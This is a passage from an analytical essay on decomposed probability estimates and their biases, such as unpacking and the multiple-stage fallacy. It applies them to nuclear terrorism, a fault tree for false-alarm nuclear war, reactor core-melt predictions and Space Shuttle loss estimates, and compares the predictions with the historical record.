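| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 23% | 61% |

People hardly noticed that about half the causes were missing, and they mostly spread those causes' share over the branches they could see. Experienced car mechanics made the same mistake. When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave the two parts a larger combined share than others had given the whole branch.

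Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose in *Support Theory* that people judge the probability of a description of an event rather than of the event itself. Describing an event in more detail, which they call *unpacking*, brings more possibilities to mind and so makes the event seem more probable. When they asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when they asked separately about accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

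Natural causes account for over 90% of deaths in the United States, so unpacking moved the first answer closer to the truth and the second further away. Unpacking raises the estimate for whatever the analyst describes in detail, whether or not that estimate was too low. Naming more routes at an OR gate tends to raise the total, while naming more steps at an AND gate tends to lower it, as with Mueller's barriers. An analyst can therefore push an estimate in either direction even if each stated probability looks reasonable.

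### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, calls the second of these effects the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president, from the early "free-for-all" to the "endgame" at the party convention. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

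One surprise is weak evidence that an estimate was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on an explanatory website, accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015. Its better argument concerns the last two stages. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, implied 75%.

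Arbital attributes the error to several causes. Forecasters estimate the probability of each stage from what they know today, when they should assume that the earlier stages have already succeeded. Even those who know to do this find it hard to imagine how much those successes would change their minds. Forecasters also treat some stages as necessary when they can be skipped. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. They avoid figures like 90% for fear of seeming overconfident. A sceptic who wants a low answer will also be tempted to list more stages.

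Suppose Silver had kept 50% for the first stage but raised the later ones to 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, because a candidate who keeps winning is probably stronger than he looked. The product is 13%, eight times Silver's figure.

The number of stages may not have been Silver's main problem, though, since a forecaster who misread the polls would have been wrong with one stage or six. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he still put Trump's chances "considerably" below 20% later in 2015, and admitted the next year that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that it was possible to recognise Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. It credits the site's readers, who objected to the site's selective use of evidence.

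The same habits can also make an event look almost certain. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, describes how listing many alternative routes to an event can inflate its estimated probability. If each of twenty independent routes has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 88%.

Dividing a period into years has a similar effect. An article from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, shows that a 10% chance of nuclear terrorism each year makes an attack almost certain (99.5%) within 50 years. Each year is a step with a 90% chance of passing without an attack, which sounds cautious. If that chance is 99% instead, the probability of an attack within 50 years falls to about 40%.

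### The case for multiplying

Yudkowsky advises people never to estimate probabilities by multiplying stages. That goes too far. The chain rule is a theorem, so the product is exactly right if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps and the analyst adds up every route. The errors on Arbital's list are all errors in the inputs or in the tree, and an analyst can correct them one at a time. (The same dispute runs through estimates of an AI takeover.)

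In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends the method. His estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, was another of Yudkowsky's examples. Kaufman says he wanted cryonics to work, and that before building his model he chose the probability at which he would sign up. He thinks listing the steps forces people to think them through and helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. His reply answers the charge that he was looking for a low number, but it doesn't show that his probabilities were properly conditional, since a sincere forecaster can get that wrong too.

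Guessing the overall probability directly, instead of step by step, has its own biases. In an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, people chose between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most chose the seven draws, although their chance of winning was only 48%. People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag with 10% red, which has a 52% chance. They overestimated the chance that several likely events would all happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely events would.

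Adding a step to a scenario can lead even professional forecasters to rate it as more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high because the added detail made a better story, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps would have exposed the error.

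Decomposition has had mixed results in experiments. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, gave 280 people ten estimation problems. Breaking a problem into factors and multiplying them improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made the answers worse for other problems. This is mildly encouraging for estimates of catastrophe, since the probabilities are extreme and uncertain. However, the researchers could check people's answers against known values, which is impossible for the probability of nuclear terrorism.

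### Checking an estimate

The easiest check is to merge several steps and estimate them again as one. If a group with enough uranium had a 50% chance of passing each of Mueller's ten barriers to building a bomb, it would succeed once in 1,024 attempts. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Mueller quotes, wrote that making a bomb from a finished design "could be done, but not on a tight schedule and not with high confidence". According to a 1977 study for Congress, which Bunn quotes, a small group with a modest machine shop might manage it. These judgements don't cover the smuggling and secrecy on Mueller's list, but they seem to imply a chance higher than one in 1,000. Someone who had read both, along with the list, might estimate 10% for the merged step. Replacing Bunn's 40% with that estimate lowers his ten-year figure from 29% to 8%.

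If the merged estimate differs from the product, the analyst should look for the reason before choosing between them. The separate steps may overlap, or the merged question may have made a real obstacle easy to overlook. It helps to have different people answer the two versions, because someone who has just worked out the product will probably anchor on it.

Analysts can also check an estimate by assuming the opposite outcome and explaining how it happened. An analyst who estimated one in a million can suppose that a group set off a bomb in a port last year, and write the history of how the group managed it. Any barrier the group could plausibly have avoided does not belong in the chain. For each remaining barrier, the analyst asks how likely this group was to pass it, given that it had passed all the earlier ones. An analyst who estimated 29% should instead explain why six attempts in ten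 years all failed. If the explanation comes easily and the same obstacle stops every attempt, the estimated chance of success for each attempt is probably too high.

Finally, the analyst can compare the product with direct estimates. Bunn notes that his 29% happens to equal the average answer in Lugar's survey. This is weak support, because the answers ranged from 0 to 100% and the question covered nuclear attacks by governments as well as by terrorists. A mismatch can be more useful. Bunn mentions analysts who put the ten-year probability at 1%. His model would give that result if the chance of getting the material were 0.6% instead of 20% and nothing else changed. Anyone who prefers the 1% can then say whether they believe the 0.6%, or which other step they think Bunn has made too likely.

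## A fault tree for nuclear war by false alarm

Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism multiplies a few single numbers, so a reader can check it by hand. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a larger model, a fault tree with a range for each uncertain input. The top event is that the United States or Russia launches nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm. Some inputs come from official counts of alarms, but the result depends mostly on others for which there is no data.

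### From a sensor to the president

American satellites look for the hot exhaust of a missile launch, and radars look for missiles in flight. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the warning system, handles a possible attack in up to three stages.

1. If one sensor system reports a possible attack, NORAD calls a *missile display conference* and operators investigate. Nearly all alarms end here.
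2. If a second kind of sensor confirms the report, NORAD calls a *threat assessment conference* and rates its confidence as high or low. In normal times, high confidence requires confirmation from more than one radar.
3. If confidence is high, NORAD calls a *missile attack conference*. Officers brief the president and the secretary of defense, who must decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated response.

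The standard of evidence drops in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote the analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of the three were enough. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, one false signal from a satellite or radar could meet that standard. Even a broken sensor could count as evidence of an attack, because NORAD worried that saboteurs might have disabled it.

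No American alarm is known to have reached the third stage. A Russian alarm roughly did in January 1995, when the warning system identified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible missile from an American submarine. Russia's leaders considered the warning and did not launch.

### The models of the 1980s

Earlier researchers had modelled parts of this sequence. Bernard Bereanu treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as one linked machine, in which a false alarm on one side automatically set off the other. In her thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, the US Navy lieutenant Marsh (1985) objects that people check the evidence throughout the sequence. She also criticises a computer model by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, in which a country retaliates automatically if it can't resolve an alarm before its own missiles are at risk.

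Marsh agrees with them that the launch policy matters. Under *launch on warning*, leaders can consider a launch on evidence from one kind of sensor, while *launch under attack* requires evidence from two kinds. She found accidental war "not very probable" under the second policy and significantly more likely under the first. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded that with launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50% of the time during a lengthy crisis.

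That figure assumes a crisis is already under way and does not include the chance that leaders would decide against launching. Barrett and colleagues kept the 1980s timing model and added both missing steps.

### The tree

An OR gate below the top event has two inputs, a mistaken launch in a calm period and a mistaken launch in a crisis.

In a calm period, a false alarm leads to a launch only if three events all occur, so the tree joins them with an AND gate: the alarm reaches a threat assessment conference, NORAD or its Russian equivalent promotes it to a missile attack conference, and the leaders order a launch. The same sequence can occur in a crisis, but an alarm still unresolved at a display conference when leaders must decide can also go straight to them. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries use launch under attack in calm periods and launch on warning in a crisis.

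Barrett and colleagues also include a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country. This matters little in their results, since in the median estimate ordinary false alarms lead to a missile attack conference about once a century and terrorism leads to one about once in 1,700 years. However, they assume that terrorists would not deliberately wait for a crisis, and they acknowledge this may be wrong.

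Some analysts think no leader would believe a warning of attack when relations were good, so Barrett and colleagues ran the model twice. Their main version, "Danger Calm", includes both branches of the tree, and "Safe Calm" leaves out launches in calm periods.

### The inputs

| Input | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences a year | 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 or 255, all equally likely | US counts, 1977–1983 |
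| Threat assessment conferences a year | None (four chances in seven) or two (three in seven) | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Hellman's count of Cuban events |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The 1962 crisis |
| Average time to resolve a display conference | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Models from the 1980s |
| Share of alarms that look like a land-based rather than a submarine attack | 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No data |
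| Chance of a launch order in a calm period | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One case, the 1995 rocket |
| Chance of a launch order in a crisis | 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No cases |

The last two rows apply once an alarm has reached a missile attack conference. Barrett and colleagues used the American counts for Russia as well, because no Russian counts are public.

The two crisis lengths come from two ways of dating the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Thirteen days passed between American leaders learning of the missiles and the agreement to remove them, but American forces stayed on raised alert for 30 days.

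The range for the probability of a crisis averages 2.7% a year, and a crisis lasts 21.5 days on average. Over the long run, the two countries would therefore spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis. Those hours account for about half of the total risk in the main version of the model.

### When the time runs out

To see why, start with the alarms that leaders cannot resolve in time. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to resolve a display conference is exponential, like the waiting times for the bomb programme. If the average is y minutes and leaders have w minutes to decide, then

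P(still unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

The table uses an average of 3.5 minutes and the most likely decision times for a crisis, which Barrett and colleagues list in their online appendix.

| Country and apparent attack | Time to decide | Chance the alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missiles | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| Russia, land-based missiles | 16 minutes | 1% |
| United States, submarine missiles | 3 minutes | 40% |
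| Russia, submarine missiles | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

A missile from a submarine close to the coast would arrive so quickly that Russian leaders would have to decide how to respond almost as soon as they heard of it.

At the average rate of 143 display conferences a year in each country, the two countries would have about 17 in a crisis of average length. If half of them looked like submarine attacks, about six would still be unresolved when time ran out. One side's leaders would therefore almost certainly face an apparent attack during a crisis. Multiplying the 2.7% chance of a crisis by an average 50% chance of a launch order gives 1.3% a year, close to the 1% that Barrett and colleagues report for crises alone.

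Their 1% figure implies that a crisis has more than a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war because of a false alarm. The low end of Kennedy's estimate for the 1962 crisis was one in three, and that covered every way the crisis could have led to war. Anyone who finds his estimate too high should also doubt this half of the model.

### Where the launch order comes from

Barrett and colleagues had no evidence for the 50%. It is the mean of a uniform prior, which they used because no leader is known to have faced a missile attack conference during a crisis.

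For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues had only one known case, the Norwegian rocket. The zero-failure formula with one trial gives the density 2(1 − p), which has an average of 33%. The case therefore lowered the estimate by 17 percentage points from the prior's average of 50%, so the result depends heavily on the prior. They say that their method is better suited to producing a range of failure rates than a single best estimate, and that its weakness may be most obvious at this step. They also note that the model makes little use of the large literature on how leaders make nuclear decisions.

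The prior matters just as much one step earlier. At the average American rate, the two countries together would have had about 63 threat assessment conferences in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. If none became a missile attack conference, the zero-failure formula gives the next one a 1-in-65 chance of becoming one. With 1.7 threat assessment conferences a year, the chance that leaders face a false alarm of an attack in a calm period would be 2.6% a year. If the chance that they then order a launch is one in three, calm periods contribute about 0.9% a year, roughly half of the total risk.

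If there had been only half as many threat assessments all along, the record would contain 32 instead of 63, and the chance of promotion would rise to 1 in 34. Leaders would face a false attack at a rate of 2.5% a year, almost the same as before. Barrett and colleagues noticed this effect when they varied the alarm rates. It means that the estimate for calm periods depends very little on the alarm counts and mainly on the length of the record and two uniform priors.

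Barrett and colleagues also treat the Norwegian rocket inconsistently. They count it as a missile attack conference when they estimate the chance of a launch order, but their formula for the previous step assumes that no alarm has ever led to such a conference. Counting it in that step too would double the estimated chance that an alarm is promoted to a conference, and so double the estimated risk from calm periods.

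### The results

A Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 draws produced these yearly probabilities of a mistaken launch:

| | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the main version, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. The most likely values are near the bottom, and a long tail of high values pulls the mean up to more than twice the median. The median happens to match Hellman's 1%, but his figure covers every cause of nuclear war.

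Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends. They think their uniform distributions probably make some inputs too high, while routes missing from the tree make the total too low. The first error could be large. The probability of war at an AND gate increases with the chance of a launch order, so using a different estimate of that chance changes the mean roughly as follows.

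| Chance of a launch order at a missile attack conference | Calm periods | Crises | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% in calm, 50% in a crisis (Barrett and colleagues) | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 5% in both | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 1% in both | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

A reader who accepts the rest of the model but thinks leaders would almost always wait for the first explosion before retaliating could get an estimate one-fortieth of the published mean.

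### Two ways to lower the risk

Barrett and colleagues used the tree to compare two proposals they thought unlikely to upset deterrence. David Mosher and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had suggested keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, had suggested secretly taking missiles off alert part of the time, so that an attacker could never know when it was safe to strike. The table gives the median yearly probabilities.

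| | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country is off alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both are off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines reduces the risk by giving leaders more time to decide. With the average inputs used above, the expected number of unresolved alarms in a crisis falls from about six to about 0.1, so only about one crisis in nine would have any. This explains the tenfold drop in the last column. In the tree, though, decision time affects only display conferences during a crisis, so the move could cut the 2% mean in the main version by at most about half, even though the median falls by two-thirds.

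The figures for alert levels follow almost directly from Barrett and colleagues' assumption that a country off alert cannot launch in response to a false alarm. If both countries are off alert half the time, half of the false alarms are harmless, and the risk halves. Podvig actually proposed staying off alert most of the time. If both countries stayed off alert throughout every calm period, the result would be the same as in Safe Calm.

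When both countries act, moving the submarines reduces the risk more than the other remedy does, whether or not a launch in a calm period is possible. This ranking is more reliable than the yearly probabilities, because an error in the chance of a launch order would affect both remedies. It still depends on how many alarms look like submarine attacks, and Barrett and colleagues had no data on that. If hardly any do, moving the submarines would reduce the risk very little.

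Both remedies could also affect risks that the tree doesn't include. A country that had promised to keep its submarines away could use the promise to prepare a surprise attack, and one country might learn to detect the other's alert level before the other could do the same. In a summary of the paper, Barrett and colleagues say that someone should study the effects on other risks, including intentional nuclear war, before recommending either option. The 2013 tree can't be used for this because it has no branch for a deliberate attack.

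### Checking the model against the record

Barrett and colleagues tested their result against the 37 years without a nuclear war between the two countries. If the yearly probability were 7.8%, the chance of 37 years without such a war would be 5%, so the record is evidence against a mean above about 8%. Their mean of 2% is well below that limit.

Almost any other estimate would pass too.

| Yearly probability | Chance of 37 years without war |
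|---|---|
| 0.02% (bottom of their range) | 99% |
| 0.9% (median) | 72% |
| 2% (mean) | 47% |
| 7% (top of their range) | 7% |

Barrett and colleagues concede that many readers will find even 8% too high for the test to be useful. The test also isn't independent of the model, because they had already used the same 37 years to estimate how often a threat assessment becomes a missile attack conference.

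They suggest checking individual steps instead, which is possible for missile attack conferences. Their median rate for these is about 1% a year, or 0.37 expected in 37 years. The record has one, over the Norwegian rocket. The estimated rate gives a 31% chance of at least one in that period, so the record fits the estimate, though it would also fit a rate several times higher. This check covers the steps up to the leaders' decision but provides no evidence about what they would decide.

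Another problem is the age of the alarm counts, which were about 30 years old when Barrett and colleagues used them and are now more than 40. NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s, so nobody outside the government can tell whether better sensors have reduced the number of alarms. Other kinds of failures have continued. In 2007 an American bomber flew with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles by mistake, and in 2010 the Air Force lost contact with 50 of its nuclear missiles for 45 minutes.

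Display conferences are also a doubtful measure of false alarms. According to Marsh, their number rose partly because NORAD had more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the rules for calling a conference. NORAD also recorded real test launches, including ones it knew about in advance. Marsh raised this objection against Sennott and Crissey, and it applies equally to Barrett and colleagues, who used the same kind of data. Operators would probably identify an expected test launch quickly, even in a crisis, so the number of ambiguous alarms may be much smaller than 43 to 255 a year.

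### Other models

Barrett extended the work in a later report for RAND, which uses simple fault trees to describe three ways that misinterpretation could lead the United States or Russia to use nuclear weapons. He noted that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk. The 2018 model of 14 routes to nuclear war also builds on the 2013 tree. It adds deliberate attacks but gives no probabilities. Its creators searched for earlier attempts to model or quantify the probability of nuclear war and found only about ten studies.

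One of those studies, Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* (2013), does estimate a total. It uses Bayes's theorem to assess three pathways over 66 years: a crisis that leads directly to nuclear war, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. The expected probability of nuclear war in that period is above 50%, which corresponds to a constant rate of at least 1% a year. This rate is about the same as Barrett and colleagues' median for false alarms alone, so the two estimates differ on how much the other causes add, or on how dangerous false alarms are.

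### What governments can use

After Hellman called for studies by prestigious scientific bodies, Congress asked the National Academies to examine methods like these. Their 2023 report cites the 2013 fault tree as an example of how the method can support qualitative analysis by structuring the problem, but it does not endorse the tree's probabilities.

The National Academies call the policy relevance of an overall risk estimate "unclear", because the uncertainties are so large and decision makers differ in how much risk they will accept. They expect more from narrower questions, such as how reliable a country's weapons are or which nuclear facilities to inspect. They also conclude that comparing the risk under different options may be more useful to a decision maker than an absolute figure, and easier to explain.

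The comparison of submarines and alert levels is a relative result, but as the National Academies point out, an analyst usually has to estimate an absolute risk first and then see how each option changes it. Errors in that estimate can therefore carry over into the comparison, especially when the two options act on different branches of the tree. If the tree overstates the danger in crises compared with calm periods, it also overstates the benefit of moving submarines. Analysts should repeat the comparison with different relative risks for crises and calm periods before relying on it.

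The second phase of the study examined how the US government assesses nuclear risk in practice. In their 2024 report, the National Academies describe many analyses of specific questions but few of the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception was a recent tool at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The command's staff use it to assess the "risk of strategic deterrence failure" separately for each nuclear-armed adversary, and they update the assessments daily. The commander sends a weekly summary to the secretary of defense, and officials briefed the president on the assessment at least twice early in the war in Ukraine.

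The tool is qualitative and concentrates on what an adversary wants and believes. The committee thought the tool paid too little attention to how the two sides' actions affect each other. The tool's official scope also excludes inadvertent and accidental launches, so the assessment that reaches the president leaves out all of the 2013 tree. The National Academies recommended sharing the tool more widely within the government, partly so that other experts could criticise it. Officials with access to NORAD's current records could also replace the counts from 1977 to 1983 with current ones and find out how many alarms look like submarine attacks, but they would still have to judge how likely a president is to order a launch.

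## How engineering estimates compared with what happened

Reactor accidents and Space Shuttle losses, unlike nuclear wars, have happened often enough to compare with the predictions. About ten reactor cores have been damaged and two Shuttles lost. These few cases are enough to rule out some of the estimates and show where others went wrong.

### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors they expected in the United States by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 each year. In the summary published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they said their accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five, which would put the core-melt figure between one in 100,000 and one in 4,000. They expected most melts to kill nobody. They put the yearly chance of an accident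 at any of the 100 plants killing 1,000 people at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. They said they could not prove they had found every important accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the overall risk much.

In 1977 the Commission asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound, since a fault tree is only a way of applying logic. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain the error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had too little data, used some incorrect statistical methods and treated common-cause failures inadequately. Other choices probably biased the figure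 upward. For example, the team gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as the crew at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a serious fire in 1975.

Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience already showed. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues counted only about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors, so by the rule of three the upper limit on the chance of a core melt was 1% a year, 200 times the study's estimate. Anyone who believed the study's estimate had to rely on the tree for all of that difference.

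The electricity industry defended the study. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the results were probably too pessimistic, and that they could be too optimistic only by a factor of less than four. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically. An official who later ran the Commission's reactor regulation, quoted in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), recalled that the decision had "a chilling effect".

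### What happened at Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after that decision, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Bartel's history for the US regulator, *WASH-1400* (2016), describes the accident. The pumps that normally carried heat away from the reactor failed, and the backup pumps didn't work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened correctly to release the pressure but then stuck open, while the control panel showed it as closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and misleading instrument readings led the operators to turn off pumps they needed.

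Rasmussen's team had been right about the type of accident. Engineers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the team found that small leaks were a more important cause of core melts. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's priorities still did not reflect the study's findings on small leaks, routine disturbances and human error. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore already useful when the Commission rejected its totals.

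But the team had no sequence in which operators turned off the pumps because they misread a meter. Bartel notes that the team had studied a plant from a different manufacturer, so its trees could not match this accident exactly. That excuses some missing details, but not this one, because operators can misread a meter at any plant.

Bartel also credits the team with predicting that the containment building would keep the radioactivity in. This is generous, because they had written that the containment would "ultimately fail" after a core melt, although they expected most of the radioactivity to stay in the building or the ground. The study was too pessimistic on this point, since the molten fuel at Three Mile Island never left the reactor vessel.

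The accident did not show that the estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year was wrong. By 2016, American water-cooled reactors had run for about 3,840 reactor-years, with this one case of core damage. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one case in that time was 17%.

### Counting accidents around the world

The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with the estimate. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. Three were at Fukushima in Japan, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Greifswald in East Germany. That is one accident per 1,906 reactor-years, more than ten times the 1975 estimate of one per 20,000. Even if the three at Fukushima count as one, the chance of six or more accidents in that many reactor-years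 would be about one in 7,000 at the estimated rate.

This is strong evidence against using the 1975 figure for all the world's reactors, which Rasmussen's team never proposed doing. The team studied American water-cooled reactors, while those at Saint-Laurent and Chernobyl had different designs that used graphite.

Raju mainly disputes the much lower figures that manufacturers quote for new designs. Areva claimed about seven core-damage accidents in ten million reactor-years for its EPR, and Westinghouse claimed about five for its AP1000. Indian officials gave a figure of one in ten million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju calculates that the probability of the rate being one in ten million or lower is about 4 in 10²⁴, if we start with no opinion about the rate and assume it is constant.

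That calculation shows that the reactors that have already run were less safe than the manufacturers say their new ones will be. It doesn't by itself refute the manufacturers' claim, which is that the new reactors are better. Raju also tries models in which safety improves exponentially over time, and finds that they still cannot plausibly reconcile the record with the claims, but this result depends on how fast an improvement the analyst is willing to consider. It is safer to conclude that no operating record supports the manufacturers' figures, and that none could for a very long time, because a hundred reactors with a rate of five in ten million per reactor per year would have one core-damage accident every 20,000 years on average.

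A fairer comparison is between the record and predictions for plants already in operation. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, collected recent predictions for 61 American reactors, along with accident rates that Thomas Cochran, Kaiser, and Lelieveld and colleagues had published after Fukushima. The table shows these alongside Raju's figures.

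| Calculation | Core-damage accidents | Reactor-years | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011: reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 630 reactor-years |
| Cochran, 2011: all power reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima once | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6 | 15,400 | 2,600 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues | 4 | 14,500 | 5,000, after a downward adjustment |
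| Kaiser | 3 | Not listed | 5,000 |
| **Predictions for 61 US reactors** | | | **10,000 to 250,000, average 20,000** |

The average prediction is the same as in 1975, and the observed worldwide rates are four to 30 times higher. For the United States alone, Siu and colleagues calculate a 90% range from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,250, which includes the average prediction. One accident is not enough evidence to show whether the American predictions are right.

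### What belongs in the count

Cochran's estimate for 2012 and Raju's lower one use different sets of six accidents. Cochran counts Fukushima as three accidents and includes Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit that was damaged in 1966. Raju counts Fukushima once, leaves out Fermi 1, and includes Saint-Laurent and Greifswald.

Raju leaves out experimental reactors because he wants the rate for commercial plants. An analyst who counts accidents at experimental reactors should also count those reactors' operating years, or the rate will be too high. Some defenders of the industry have instead added operating years from other kinds of reactors, which can make the rate too low. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper that argued the 1975 core-melt figure could not be too low, included US Navy reactors in one of its three data sets. Lewis and colleagues had already called the Navy's 2,000 reactor-years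 "of questionable applicability".

The number of accidents also depends on how an accident is defined. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* selected accidents by their cost in dollars and found over three times as many as studies that relied on the official international severity scale. Its list is more useful for studying how often expensive accidents happen, but many of them involved no core damage, so it can't be used to test a core-damage estimate.

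Raju argues for counting Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute operating years to the total. That is right for the average rate per reactor, but a single tsunami caused all three accidents, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated ones would. A confidence interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. Someone estimating how often the world will face a nuclear disaster should count Fukushima once. With 400 reactors running, Kaiser's rate would mean a disaster about every 12 years.

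The most difficult question is whether accidents at old plants are evidence about the risk at today's plants. Siu and colleagues object that a worldwide count of accidents treats all reactors as alike, although predictions for American boiling-water reactors alone differ by a factor of 20. The count also ignores the improvements that operators made after each accident. In 2015 the regulator's staff used this argument to reject a call to use a worldwide accident rate in the licence review for Davis-Besse, the plant where acid had nearly eaten through the reactor's lid.

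Plants have changed, but an analyst who excludes every accident whose cause has since been fixed will always end up with none. The accidents also show how often engineers overlooked something, and fixing one oversight doesn't remove the others. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency compares calculated core-damage frequencies to show how much safer newer generations of reactors are. That comparison can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about how accurate such calculations are.

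A long period without accidents would be better evidence of improvement. American reactors have run for more than 3,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without core damage. If they averaged one core-damage accident per 1,900 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would be about 20%, so the record is only weak evidence that the rate is lower.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA had less excuse for its estimates, because there was already a long record of rocket failures. The Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix on the Shuttle's reliability for its report. He found that engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100 flights, while managers put it at one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that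 if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

He compared both with the record of earlier rockets, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about one in 24. He thought great care might reduce the failure rate to below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000.

The Shuttle flew 135 times. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th, in 2003, so the overall rate was about one loss in 68 flights.

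| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.001 | About one in a million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |

The managers' figure did not come from a fault tree. Bartel writes that NASA had adopted fault trees in the 1960s but began to back away from them because the results were so uncertain. The Shuttle's record is therefore mainly evidence against the managers' confidence, and it supports the engineers' rough judgement.

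Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used a full risk model to estimate the risk of each past flight. They started from the Shuttle's current design and put back the faults that engineers had fixed. They got a risk of roughly one in ten for the earliest flights and one in 90 for the last. At one in ten, the chance of losing no more than one Shuttle in the first 25 flights was 27%, so the result is consistent with the record. But the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model, and it would have been harder to get such a high figure in 1981. Even the engineers' estimates of the risk on the early flights seem to have been about ten times too low.

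### The errors that recur

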